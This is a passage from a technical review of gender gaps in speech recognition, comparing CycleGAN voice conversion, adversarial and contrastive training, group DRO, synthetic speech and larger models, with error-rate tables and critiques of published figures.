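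When a recogniser replaces exact reconstruction, the generative network no longer needs to store every detail of the original, but it could still hide signals in its output. Chu and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever one network trains through another. In the augmented cyclic model, the recognisers continue to learn from converted speech, so they could come to rely on traces that real speech does not contain. The model also trains them on real recordings, which should limit this.

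### When men and women say different things

Making two collections of recordings match also causes errors if their content differs. Suppose 80% of the men's recordings are "yes" and 20% are "no", while the women's are half and half. For the converted men's speech to match the women's collection exactly, at least 30 of every 100 recordings must change from "yes" to "no", so a better match means more wrong words. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a method that makes two groups' data indistinguishable cannot keep errors low in both if the groups differ in how often each answer occurs.

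*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that matching the groups can introduce an error that nobody can observe without labels from the target group. It also gives an example in which adaptation is impossible because the groups do not overlap and no other assumptions are made. Converting speech depends on such an assumption, that men and women use the same speech sounds in similar proportions and differ only in their voices.

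TIMIT satisfies this assumption unusually well because its male and female recordings share much of their text, although CycleGAN does not use this to form pairs. All 630 speakers read the same two sentences, which make up 1,260 of the 6,300 recordings. Another 3,150 recordings come from 450 sentences read by seven speakers each. If those seven had been chosen at random, about 92% of these sentences would have had at least one male and one female reader. Only the remaining 1,890 recordings (30%) are of sentences read by a single person. The test remains fair in one respect, in that no text appears in both the training and test portions apart from the two sentences that everyone read.

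Collections of male and female speech from everyday sources would differ more. If the men's speech came from news broadcasts and the women's from telephone calls, the discriminators could tell them apart by vocabulary, speaking style or microphone, and the generators would learn to change those along with the voice.

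## What the spectrogram conversion experiments found

The main tests of these converters on male and female speech appeared between 2017 and 2019 and used TIMIT and WSJ, with recognisers trained from scratch. Their results concern recognisers of that period trained without transcribed speech from one sex, the condition in which the gap is widest.

### Error rates after training on one sex

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues first trained one recogniser on men and another on women, then tested each on both. Park and colleagues did the same on TIMIT with a different recogniser. *Gender domain adaptation for automatic speech recognition* (Sokolov and Savchenko, 2020) reports single-sex training on a much larger dataset, LibriSpeech, with 465 hours of women's speech and 496 hours of men's.

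| Experiment | Test speakers | Matched training | Mismatched training | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, TIMIT (PER) | Women | 23.2% | 30.7% | 7.5 |
| | Men | 22.5% | 42.8% | 20.3 |
| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, WSJ (WER) | Women | 6.7% | 16.4% | 9.7 |
| | Men | 8.2% | 27.7% | 19.5 |
| Park and colleagues, TIMIT | Women | 20.8% | 29.8% | 9.0 |
| | Men | 20.3% | 35.9% | 15.6 |
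| Sokolov and Savchenko, LibriSpeech "test-clean" (WER) | Women | 7.9% | 9.8% | 1.9 |
| | Men | 7.4% | 8.7% | 1.3 |

Park and colleagues call their measure WER, but their rates are so close to the other TIMIT figures that they probably counted speech sounds.

Training on the opposite sex multiplied the WER on WSJ by 2.4 for women and 3.4 for men, but on LibriSpeech by only about 1.2 for each. One likely reason is the amount of speech, since each half of LibriSpeech has roughly twelve times as much as each half of WSJ. Each half of LibriSpeech also has more than 1,100 speakers, so some of the men will have high pitch or short vocal tracts, and some of the women low pitch or long ones. The design of the recogniser must matter too, because Garnerin and colleagues found factors of about 1.35 and 1.4 with nearly the same number of hours from LibriSpeech.

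### The share of the gap closed

To compare the converters, one can divide the fall in error by the largest fall that matched training would have achieved:

share closed = (mismatched error − adapted error) / (mismatched error − matched error)

Retraining the recogniser on men's speech, both original and converted to female, reduced the WER for women on WSJ from 16.38% to 9.46%. Matched training gave 6.71%, so retraining closed (16.38 − 9.46) / (16.38 − 6.71) = 72% of the gap to matched training. The table gives this percentage for each experiment with a matched baseline.

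| Method | Dataset | Women | Share | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on original and converted speech, three discriminators | TIMIT | 30.7% → 24.1% | 88% | 42.8% → 33.3% | 47% |
| | WSJ | 16.4% → 9.5% | 72% | 27.7% → 12.4% | 78% |
| Converting the test speech, three discriminators | TIMIT | 32.1% → 25.8% | 71% | 42.8% → 37.0% | 29% |
| | WSJ | 16.4% → 13.2% | 33% | 27.7% → 15.7% | 61% |
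| Retraining on converted speech, augmented cyclic model | TIMIT | 30.7% → 23.5% | 97% | Not reported | – |
| Ordinary CycleGAN of Park and colleagues | TIMIT | 29.8% → 20.8% | 100% | 35.9% → 26.0% | 63% |
| Two-encoder model of Park and colleagues | TIMIT | 29.8% → 21.7% | 90% | 35.9% → 29.0% | 44% |

Drops of 6 to 15 points are too large to be luck. On the TIMIT validation set, which has different speakers, retraining with three discriminators gives nearly the same shares, 87% for women and 52% for men. The WSJ results are also encouraging because Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained the generators on TIMIT and used them on WSJ without further training. The generators must have learned something about male and female speech that was not specific to TIMIT's speakers and sentences.

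Retraining the recogniser closed more of the gap than converting the test speech did in all four comparisons. This is expected, since a retrained recogniser can adjust to the converter's flaws and also has the original recordings to learn from. On TIMIT, adding the originals to the converted training speech lowered the PER for women from 25.4% to 24.1%, but made almost no difference for men (33.5% to 33.3%). Hosseini-Asl and colleagues consider converting the test speech more widely applicable, since it leaves the recogniser unchanged, but it closed only a third of the gap for women on WSJ.

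### The gender gap that remained

The 72% share compares two ways of recognising the same women, so it doesn't measure how much the gap between women and men on a single recogniser shrank. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues don't report the retrained recogniser's error rate on men, the sex it was first trained on, so its gender gap can't be calculated. Adding a large amount of converted women's speech could have raised or lowered men's errors.

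When only the test speech changes, the other sex's error rate stays the same, so the calculation is possible:

| Recogniser | Gender gap before conversion | Gender gap after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men, TIMIT (PER) | +9.6 points | +3.2 points |
| Trained on women, TIMIT (PER) | −19.6 points | −13.8 points |
| Trained on men, WSJ (WER) | +8.2 points | +5.0 points |
| Trained on women, WSJ (WER) | −21.0 points | −9.0 points |

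These figures assume that it is already known whose speech to convert. Even so, the remaining WER gaps of 5 and 9 points are wider than most average gaps in working systems trained on both sexes.

Hsu and colleagues report results for both sexes after adaptation. They trained a recogniser only on men's speech, using their autoencoder's content features. Compared with a recogniser trained on ordinary spectrogram features, PER fell from 32.8% to 26.2% for women and rose from 21.0% to 22.0% for men. The gender gap narrowed by 7.6 points, from 11.8 to 4.2, but 1 point of that came from worse results for men.

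### Men's larger remaining errors

Women gained a larger share of their possible improvement than men did on TIMIT, and a smaller share on WSJ. The reversal is mostly because the possible improvement for men was about twice as large on WSJ. In every test, men ended further above their matched error rate than women did. After retraining with three discriminators, men were 10.8 points above their matched rate on TIMIT and 4.2 on WSJ, compared with 0.9 and 2.8 for women. After conversion of the test speech, men were 14.5 and 7.5 points above it, compared with 2.5 and 6.5 for women. In the CycleGAN test by Park and colleagues, men were 5.7 points above it and women were zero points above theirs.

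Retraining a recogniser for men uses the generator that turns women's speech into men's, while converting men's test recordings uses the one that turns men's speech into women's. Men ended further from their matched rate with both, so the direction of conversion doesn't explain this.

The amount of training speech probably explains part of it on TIMIT. With NIST's suggested split, a perfect converter would turn the women's recordings into only 136 male voices, while the matched baseline for men would have 326. The men's recordings, however, would supply more than twice as many female voices as the matched baseline for women. A perfect converter could therefore score over 100% for women and might never reach 100% for men. But this effect is unlikely to account for all 10.8 points, because when Hosseini-Asl and colleagues added the men's real speech to the women's in their second paper, women's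 PER fell by only 2.7 points.

WSJ has equal amounts of speech from each sex, so something else must explain the result there. On LibriSpeech, training on the other sex hurt recognition of men slightly less than recognition of women, so the cause isn't male speech in general. None of the papers investigates the cause.

### Which words the converter corrected

The first paper by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues prints about 50 WSJ sentences with the transcripts before and after conversion. They chose the examples, so the list shows what kinds of errors occurred but not how often each did.

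Many of the errors involve hissing sounds. The recogniser trained on men transcribed a woman's "said the sales" as "fed the fails", and spelled NASA with an F in place of the S. An "s" from a shorter vocal tract tends to have its energy at higher frequencies, so hers may not have matched any "s" in the men's recordings. Conversion corrected "said the sales" but not NASA. In another sentence, conversion apparently shifted the sound too far, and "cigar smoking" became "sugar smoking". The recogniser trained on women made a similar mistake with a converted male voice, transcribing "sealed" as "shield".

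Conversion also corrected other consonants and some vowels. The recogniser had transcribed "guys" as "dies", "let" as "light" and "rates" as "routes", and it got all three right after conversion. But conversion also introduced errors. In the sentence with "guys", the recogniser transcribed "saying" correctly from the woman's own voice but as "seeing" after conversion.

Other errors, such as "one" for "won" and "great full" for "grateful", remained because the words sound alike. A decoder with a strong language model would correct most of these. It might also have rejected "fed the fails", in which case a converter would have fewer errors to correct in a current system.

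### One discriminator or three

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute their success to the three frequency-band discriminators. With one discriminator for each sex, retraining on original and converted speech closed only 22% of the gap for women and 3% for men on TIMIT. Converting the test speech slightly raised PER, from 32.1% to 32.6% for women and from 42.8% to 43.4% for men.

Park and colleagues' experiment contradicts this as a general rule. Their ordinary CycleGAN also had one discriminator per sex, and it closed the whole gap for women and 63% of it for men. For men, that was better than three discriminators had done on TIMIT by either route. They appear to have converted the test speech, as they did when removing noise, which makes the result more striking.

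The two teams used different recognisers and different input. Park and colleagues converted spectrograms with 80 mel bands, while the earlier team's had 161 evenly spaced frequencies. Mel bands are broad at high frequencies and blur the harmonics there, so Park and colleagues' generator may have had less fine detail to reproduce. They also trained on short segments of 20 slices. Any of these differences could have made one discriminator sufficient. Conversion between male and female speech does not require three discriminators, although they evidently worked well as a fix for the earlier team's converter.

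The two-encoder model of Park and colleagues did worse than their ordinary CycleGAN mainly on men (29.0% against 26.0%).

### What the 97% result required

Among the three retraining methods from Hosseini-Asl and colleagues and their predecessors, the augmented cyclic model has the highest share, at 97% for women. But it solves an easier problem, because it starts with a recogniser already trained on transcribed women's speech. That recogniser had a PER of 23.22% on women, and a new recogniser trained on the converted men's speech reached 23.46%.

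Someone in this position would have no reason to use the new recogniser by itself. The 97% shows that the converted speech was almost as good for training as the real recordings of women, but not that one can close 97% of the gap without transcripts from women. Without them, the figure is 88%, from the three-discriminator CycleGAN, or 100% if one accepts the result of Park and colleagues.

### Errors and omissions in the published figures

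Several numbers in the first paper are described incorrectly. The abstract gives an average "relative" improvement of 11.10% in WER on WSJ, but that figure is the mean of two absolute reductions, 6.92 percentage points for women and 15.27 for men. The relative reductions were much larger, at 42% for women and 55% for men, so the abstract understates the result.

For TIMIT, the abstract gives an average of 7.41%. This matches neither the mean fall in PER (8.04 points with original and converted speech together, 7.28 points with converted speech alone) nor the relative reductions with both kinds of speech (21% for women, 22% for men).

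The baseline PER on women for the recogniser trained on men also has two values, 30.688% in the retraining results and 32.085% in the results for converted test speech. A second training run is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same recogniser's PER on men is 22.516% in both places. If the lower value is correct, converting the test speech closed 66% of the gap for women instead of 71%.

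Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also say that they improved on the method of Hsu and colleagues by 2.067%, from 26.20% to 24.133%. This is again a difference in points, and it compares two different recognisers. Women's PER started at 32.8% with the earlier team's recogniser and 30.7% with the later team's, so each method reduced it by 6.6 points. The CycleGAN closed about 64% of the gap to training on real speech from both sexes, compared with 41% for the earlier method. A fair ranking would require testing both methods with the same recogniser.

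None of the four papers reports how much the results for male and female speech vary between training runs, which is their most serious omission. The second paper repeats its main digit image experiments four times with different samples and reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 4 points of accuracy, but for speech it gives only one number per condition. TIMIT also has few women to test on, at most 56 outside NIST's suggested training portion. The two baselines differ by an unexplained 1.4 points, so it is reasonable not to rank methods that differ by less than that. The broad finding, that conversion removed a large part of the errors from mismatched training, does not depend on such small differences.

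### Real speech from both sexes

Matched training is a convenient reference point, but a developer who has transcribed speech from both sexes would normally train on all of it. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues tested this on TIMIT. Women's PER was 23.2% after training on women's real speech alone and 20.5% after training on real speech from both sexes. They then added men's speech converted to female by three different methods:

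| Training speech | Ordinary CycleGAN | Three discriminators | Augmented cyclic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted men's speech only | 30.1% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Women's real speech and converted men's speech | 28.4% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Real speech from both sexes and converted men's speech | 22.8% | 19.6% | 18.4% |

Training the recogniser on real speech from both sexes gave a PER of 20.5%, lower than any converter achieved without real women's speech in the training data. The best combination of real and converted speech reduced the PER by a further 2.1 points, or 10%. Conversion therefore worked better here as a supplement to women's transcribed speech than as a replacement for it.

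Adding converted men's speech to the women's recordings also worked better than adding the unconverted originals, with error rates of 19.1% or 19.0% compared with 20.5%. One would expect this if the generators moved men's voices into the female range and preserved the words.

The ordinary CycleGAN's results are odd. Adding its output to women's real speech raised the PER from 23.2% to 28.4%. If the generator had mostly copied the men's speech, the PER should have been near 20.5%. If it had badly damaged the speech, training on its output alone should have given a much higher PER than training on the originals, but the figures were 30.1% and 30.7%, respectively. A failed training run could explain this, and repeating the run would have tested that.

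The results include no error rates for men, so they don't show whether the extra 2.1 points narrowed the gender gap or whether men gained just as much. The experiment also lacks a control that adds variety in a simpler way. The converted recordings enlarge the training set by more than two-thirds, and rule-based changes to pitch and formants, such as those Fucci and colleagues later applied to TED talks, might have achieved a similar improvement without a generative network.

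On WSJ, the comparison is less favourable to conversion. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report a WER of 5.55% for a recogniser trained on the full training set, compared with 9.46% on women and 12.39% on men for the best adapted recognisers. The 5.55% covers the whole test set and is not broken down by sex, but it is lower than both matched rates (6.71% and 8.16%), as one would expect with twice as much training speech. Sokolov and Savchenko found the same pattern on LibriSpeech. Training on speech from the other sex, the same sex and both gave WERs of 9.8%, 7.9% and 4.6% for women and 8.7%, 7.4% and 4.0% for men. Doubling the training data by adding the other sex's speech reduced errors more than replacing the other sex's speech with the same sex's.

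The practical case for conversion depends on women's speech being available but too expensive to transcribe. TIMIT is a poor example of that, because a few people could transcribe the women's training speech in a day or so, and using the transcripts gave an error rate of 20.5%, compared with 24.1% for the three-discriminator converter. The transfer to WSJ is more persuasive, because generators trained on a few hours of TIMIT improved a recogniser trained on about 40 hours of other speech. But Hosseini-Asl and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative, which is to add the transcribed women's speech from TIMIT to the men's speech from WSJ and retrain. That might have worked well, because small amounts of real speech from the missing sex brought much of the benefit in the experiments that varied the mix of speakers.

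### Later work and newer recognisers

No one appears to have published a replication of the three-discriminator or augmented cyclic experiments on male and female speech with a recogniser from the 2020s. The closest is still the 2019 test by Park and colleagues, which used TIMIT and an older design with a separate acoustic model.

Later researchers adapted the network for other purposes, and their results provide no evidence on the gender gap. *Improving Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech via Speech Enhancement with Multi-Discriminators CycleGAN* (2021) uses it to clean noisy recordings. One version has a separate network for each sex, and another has eight, one for each combination of sex and type of noise, but none converts men's speech into women's. *Data Augmentation Methods for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Distant-Talk Scenarios* (2021) cites the male and female experiments and uses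 several discriminators to make clean or synthetic speech resemble noise-reduced recordings from distant microphones.

Sokolov and Savchenko, who also cite the first paper, started with a recogniser trained on all of LibriSpeech and fine-tuned one copy on men and another on women. Men's WER on "test-clean" fell from 4.0% to 3.8%, and women's stayed at 4.6%. They repeated the test on 24 non-native speakers of English. Fine-tuning on everyone reduced the WER to 20.1% for men and 18.4% for women, while separate versions for each sex reached 20.0% and 18.1%. The recogniser had already been trained on both sexes and gained little from specialising in one, so there is probably little mismatch left for a converter to remove. ElGhazaly and colleagues' results with Whisper also suggest this. When they fine-tuned it on one sex only, women's WER was 0.9 points higher with the model tuned on men than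 with the one tuned on women, and men's was 1.1 points higher with the model tuned on women, so even a perfect converter could have lowered WER by only about a point.

The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* lists two later uses of gender conversion in speech recognition: the rule-based method of Fucci and colleagues and a 2021 study by Sarı and colleagues. Sarı and colleagues converted speech with an adversarial autoencoder, which combines an encoder and decoder with a discriminator.

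The nearest test on a current type of recogniser is in the second 2025 paper by ElGhazaly and colleagues, who fine-tuned Whisper small using voice-converted speech. Their converter, a ready-made speech generator called XTTS-v2, takes the words from one recording and the voice from another, by a speaker of the opposite sex. They converted the Fair-Speech training recordings and added the results to the originals. The table compares this approach with Whisper small without fine-tuning and with fine-tuning on equal numbers of real recordings from men and women. CognoSpeak consists of interviews that a computerised agent held with people who had dementia, mild cognitive impairment or neither.

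| Test set | Untouched Whisper, women / men | Balanced real speech, women / men | Real and converted speech, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | 7.06% / 15.23% | 5.71% / 10.14% | 5.45% / 9.90% |
| LibriSpeech "test-other" | 7.31% / 7.91% | 7.95% / 8.78% | 8.41% / 9.31% |
| EdAcc | 29.11% / 31.34% | 26.33% / 29.13% | 26.80% / 29.48% |
| CognoSpeak | 20.08% / 21.14% | 16.58% / 17.54% | 17.60% / 18.65% |

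Men's disadvantage on Fair-Speech fell by nearly half with either converted speech or balanced real speech, from 8.17 points to 4.45 and 4.43 respectively. The two runs used the same learning rate and batch size, and the balanced set could include up to 91% of the original recordings, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the converted speech. The converted speech did not narrow the gap further. It lowered error rates by about a quarter of a point on Fair-Speech and raised them by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the other three test sets.

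This result does not refute the TIMIT and WSJ experiments, because the starting conditions were different. Whisper's training data already included both sexes, men had the higher error rate, and women made more of the fine-tuning recordings than men did. Converting every speaker's speech to the opposite sex could therefore add little new information. A test closer to the original question would train a modern recogniser from scratch on one sex, then compare converted speech with the same number of hours of real speech from the other sex.

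## Other remedies: training objectives, synthetic speech and larger models

Instead of converting the spectrograms a recogniser receives, a developer can change its training objective, the recordings it is trained on, or its size. For each remedy, it matters whether the group with more errors gets better transcripts, whether the other group gets worse ones, and whether the product needs to know the speaker's gender when in use, as a converter for incoming speech does. Many tests of these remedies compare accents, ages or languages, so their results may not apply to differences between men and women.

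### Hiding gender from the recogniser

The vectors that an encoder makes from a spectrogram usually contain information about the speaker's gender as well as the words. Adversarial training aims to remove the gender information and keep the words. The developer attaches a small classifier to the encoder and trains the classifier to predict the speaker's gender from the vectors, while training the encoder to make those predictions fail. A CycleGAN trains its generator against its discriminator in the same way, but on whole spectrograms.

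The usual technique is gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky proposed in 2015. To improve a network, a training program calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the error. These slopes, called gradients, pass backwards from the output towards the input. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the classifier. It passes the vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients by −λ on their way back, so the step that improves the classifier also pushes the encoder to make its guesses worse:

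- classifier settings: c ← c − η × ∂L_group/∂c
- encoder settings: e ← e − η × (∂L_text/∂e − λ × ∂L_group/∂e)

Here L_text is the transcription loss, L_group is the classifier's loss, η is the step size, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the group relative to getting the words right. The developer discards the classifier after training, so the method needs group labels only during training.

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FairASR*, combined gradient reversal with contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to give matching recordings similar vectors and other recordings different ones. Their matching pair is a recording i and a copy i⁺ with random blocks of its spectrogram blanked out. The loss is

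−log [ exp(s(i, i⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where s measures similarity, the sum covers everything else in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar recordings. A second loss treats all speakers from the same group as matching. Kim and colleagues send this one through a gradient reversal layer, so the encoder learns the opposite and mixes the groups together.

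They started with a small encoder trained on LibriSpeech, trained it further with these losses on Fair-Speech, and then fine-tuned it to transcribe. The table shows the WER on 2,550 test recordings. The model in the last row uses a separate output network for each loss.

| Training | WER, women | WER, men | Gap in points | Gap relative to the men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 5.31% | 8.00% | −2.69 | −33.6% |
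| With reversal, λ = 0.1 (main version) | 5.68% | 8.47% | −2.79 | −32.9% |
| With reversal, λ = 0.01 | 5.64% | 8.71% | −3.07 | −35.2% |
| With reversal, λ = 1 | 5.46% | 8.26% | −2.80 | −33.9% |
| With reversal, λ = 0.1, separate networks | 5.65% | 8.68% | −3.03 | −34.9% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method significantly reduces disparities between groups, but their figures for gender show otherwise. In all four versions with reversal, both sexes had more errors and the gap in percentage points was wider. The relative gap narrowed only in the main version, where the ratio of men's errors to women's fell from 1.51 to 1.49. Ginjala and colleagues' estimated threshold for differences due to chance in training is more than thirty times as large as that drop.

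The relative gap between ethnic groups fell further, from 53.3% to 48.9%, but again because results got worse. WER rose from 8.9% to 9.5% for Black speakers, who had the most errors, and from 4.1% to 4.9% for Hispanic speakers, who had the fewest. Kim and colleagues also point to Whisper large-v2's wider relative gender gap, but Whisper makes fewer errors for both sexes than the main version does.

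The training may not have targeted gender, which could explain the weak result there. Kim and colleagues give age, accent and regional background as examples of the labels they hid, but don't say whether gender was one of them.

Hiding gender may also be the wrong aim. Attanasio and colleagues found that women's errors were lower relative to men's when gender was more readable. If that link is causal, hiding gender on Fair-Speech would narrow the gap by making women's transcripts worse. In the main version of *FairASR*, errors rose by 7% for women and 6% for men. The difference fits this prediction but is far too small to confirm it.

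Information about the kind of voice could also help an encoder choose the right vowel, because the same formant frequency can belong to different vowels in a long and a short vocal tract. Removing that information could therefore raise errors for everyone.

Models that encode a speaker's gender also do not always produce unequal results. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight language models that accept speech. Most could identify a speaker's gender accurately when asked, and most also transcribed speech and answered spoken questions about equally well across groups. According to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a large evaluation of emotion recognition found that bias in a model's internal features does not always match bias in its results.

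### Matching male and female versions of a sentence

ElGhazaly and colleagues used contrastive training in a way that tells the encoder what to keep as well as what to ignore. They already had a copy of each Fair-Speech training recording in a voice of the opposite sex. Their loss pulls the vectors of the original and the copy together, and pushes both away from three recordings with different words. The total is

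L = (1 − α) × transcription loss + α × contrastive loss

They fine-tuned Whisper small with two values of α. The table gives WER for women and men on four test sets.

| Version of Whisper small | Learning rate | Fair-Speech | LibriSpeech "test-other" | EdAcc | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 7.1% / 15.2% | 7.3% / 7.9% | 29.1% / 31.3% | 20.1% / 21.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 5.2% / 8.4% | 12.6% / 13.1% | 39.1% / 40.8% | 43.6% / 42.2% |
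| Contrastive, α = 0.05 | 10⁻⁵ | 5.2% / 9.3% | 11.2% / 12.4% | 36.8% / 37.7% | 46.3% / 43.1% |
| Contrastive, α = 0.2 | 10⁻⁷ | 5.6% / 10.1% | 8.2% / 9.0% | 26.3% / 29.1% | 19.3% / 20.8% |

ElGhazaly and colleagues recommend the version with α = 0.2 because its accuracy held up on speech unlike its training data. But training also changed Whisper much less in this version, because it used the same low learning rate as their fine-tuning on balanced real speech. That fine-tuning used no contrastive loss, yet its error rates were within about 0.2 points of the α = 0.2 version's on the first three test sets and roughly 3 points lower on CognoSpeak. The low learning rate is therefore a simpler explanation for the sustained accuracy than the contrastive loss. At the higher learning rate, adding the contrastive loss raised men's WER on Fair-Speech by 0.9 points and left women's unchanged.

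A narrow gender gap can mislead when errors rise for both groups. On EdAcc, the version with α = 0.05 has the narrowest gap, 0.85 points compared with 2.23 for untouched Whisper, but men's errors rose by 20% and women's by 26%. ElGhazaly and colleagues cite this case when they argue for reporting the change in the worse-served group's error rate alongside the gap.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

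Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all recordings, so a small group with many errors has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's settings and L_g for the average loss on group g. In practice, each group has a weight q_g, and the training program repeatedly multiplies this weight by exp(η × L_g) and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Groups with a high loss gain weight, and their recordings then change the model more.

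Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, explain why group DRO goes wrong with speech. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct transcript. The model calculates that probability by multiplying a value for every time step, so longer recordings tend to have a higher loss even when the transcript is right. In their data, Spanish had many long recordings, and group DRO gave it a large weight although it was among the best-recognised languages.

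The weights can also become very unequal. Suppose the losses of two groups stay at 3 and 1, and η is 0.001. Each update multiplies the ratio of their weights by e^0.002. After 3,000 updates, the first group has about 400 times the weight of the second, so the model has almost stopped learning from the second.

CTC-DRO makes two changes. It calculates each group's loss on batches with about the same total length of audio, and it divides the loss by the group's current weight plus a constant α:

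new q_g ∝ q_g × exp(η × L_g / (q_g + α))

A group with a large weight now gains less from each update. With α = 0.1, the weights in the example settle at 0.8 and 0.2.

Bartelds and colleagues tested CTC-DRO on differences between languages, not between men and women. They fine-tuned two multilingual models on sets of six languages, in 14 combinations of model, languages and amount of data. CTC-DRO lowered the character error rate of the worst-performing language in all 14 combinations and the average rate in 13. In one set, the rate for Japanese fell from 90.0% to 57.5% and the average from 26.0% to 24.3%. Ordinary group DRO raised the average rate in all 14 combinations and the rate of the worst-performing language in seven.

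Like adversarial training, the method needs group labels only in training. Whether it would help with gender is unknown. It may not if men's higher error rate on Fair-Speech comes largely from some of the men, such as Black men, because weighting all men equally would direct much of the extra training to speakers whom the recogniser already transcribes well. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes a test on 26 accent groups that combined group DRO with two other objectives. The combination lowered the average WER, but it narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups only in some configurations.

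### Finding badly served speakers by voice

A developer may have no demographic labels. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, looked for badly served users of Amazon's Alexa in two ways. In the first, they used US census data to find ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents shared a demographic trait. They then chose the trait with the largest drop in the recogniser's confidence, but did not name it in the paper.

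The second method needed no demographic data. A network converted each speaker's recording of the device's wake word into a list of numbers representing their voice, and an algorithm sorted the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices. Dheram and colleagues then picked the 10% of clusters where the recogniser was least confident. Speakers in these clusters made up 10% of the population and had a WER 65% higher than everyone else's. The speakers selected by ZIP code made up only 0.8% of the population, and their WER was 42% higher.

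Voice clusters probably largely separate men from women, since pitch and formants are prominent features of a voice, but Dheram and colleagues did not analyse who was in the clusters. They also found that three human transcribers all disagreed more often on speech from the badly served clusters (16.7% of recordings against 11.8%). Some of the measured errors may therefore be mistakes in the reference transcripts.

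They tested remedies only on the ZIP code groups:

| Change to the recogniser | WER of the worse-served group | WER of everyone else | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.3% |
| More training speech from the worse-served group | 5% lower | 1.6% higher | 46.2% |
| Group membership as an extra input | 10% lower | 1.6% higher | 38.5% |
| Both | 9% lower | 1.6% higher | 40.0% |

The first remedy raised the group's share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%, using transcripts from a stronger recogniser instead of human ones. The gap narrowed mostly because the group's WER fell. If everyone else's WER had not risen, the gap would still have narrowed to about 48%.

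The extra input worked better, but it requires knowing each speaker's group when the system is in use. A ZIP code is also a poor guide to how someone speaks. When Dheram and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the group by sound, it assigned only 40% of the recordings from those ZIP codes to the group. Sampling more speech from voice clusters with high error rates would avoid both problems, but they left that for later work.

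The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes another label-free method, DENOASR, which removes noise only from recordings that it estimates to be hard to understand. DENOASR narrowed the gap between women and men but slightly raised overall WER, so at least one sex must have had more errors than before. The survey objects to some other methods that alter a speaker's voice before recognition, because they adapt the user to the model. It recommends them only as a stopgap when a developer cannot change the model. The same objection applies to converting women's spectrograms into men's.

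### Synthetic speech for children and less-recorded languages

Voice-converted speech did little to improve Whisper, which had already been trained on speech from both sexes. Synthetic speech can help more where recordings are scarce, as they are for children and many languages.

Unlike voice conversion, text-to-speech software can produce sentences that nobody has recorded. Voice cloning lets it imitate a particular speaker from a short sample. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) tests this on two collections of children's speech, ENNI and MyST. Before any training on cloned voices, the recogniser had a WER of 19.8% on real speech from ENNI and 7.7% on synthetic speech. In one experiment, training on synthetic speech lowered these rates to 16.4% and 2.1%. Errors fell by 17% on real speech and 73% on synthetic speech, so testing only on synthetic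 speech would have greatly overstated the improvement for real children.

The text used to generate the synthetic speech also affected the results. Training on synthetic speech with text from MyST raised the WER on real ENNI recordings from 19.8% to 24.5%, while using text from ENNI lowered it to 17.7%. These results concern age rather than gender, but they suggest that anyone testing a remedy for the gender gap should use real recordings of both sexes, not converted ones.

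Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Phoneme-guided TTS augmentation for ASR*, also found that the choice of text for synthetic speech affects recognition errors. Adding synthetic speech with randomly chosen text lowered errors on 11 test sets for at least one ratio of synthetic to real speech. Choosing the text according to which speech sounds occur in the real data produced fewer errors than random choice on nine of them. They report relative reductions in WER of up to 19.3%, but give no separate results for men and women.

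Synthetic voices can also vary too little. *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR* (2025) attributes disappointing results in earlier work to differences between synthetic and real speech. It examines the effects of pitch, the length of speech sounds, the number of speakers and the recording environment.

An experiment with Hausa, a West African language, comes closest to a test on gender. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) replaced 250 or 400 of 500 hours of real training speech with synthetic speech, all of it in male voices. The fine-tuned models still had a slightly higher WER for men on average, by 1.8 points on one test set and 1.3 on another. The difference in character error rate was at most 0.6 points. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a pre-trained model on one sex barely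 harmed recognition of the other. The male voices may still have caused some harm, because the models might have recognized women even better if the synthetic voices had been of both sexes.

### Larger models and language-model decoders

Whisper small and medium were trained on the same speech, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size. In the nine-model comparison by Ginjala and colleagues, medium made fewer errors than small for both sexes in both datasets, and on Fair-Speech the improvement was larger for men than for women.

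Adding a pretrained language model has a less consistent effect. On Fair-Speech, the two Qwen3-ASR systems made the fewest errors on men, but they did so much better on women that they also had the highest ratios of male to female error.

Ambilduke and colleagues report that most recent speech language models perform similarly across groups, but their scoring method makes differences look small. They average accuracy (100% minus WER) over datasets. WERs of 3.1% for women and 6.8% for men become accuracies of 96.9% and 93.2%, which look similar even though the error rate for men is more than twice as high. They also cap WER at 100%, which hides how bad the worst transcripts are.

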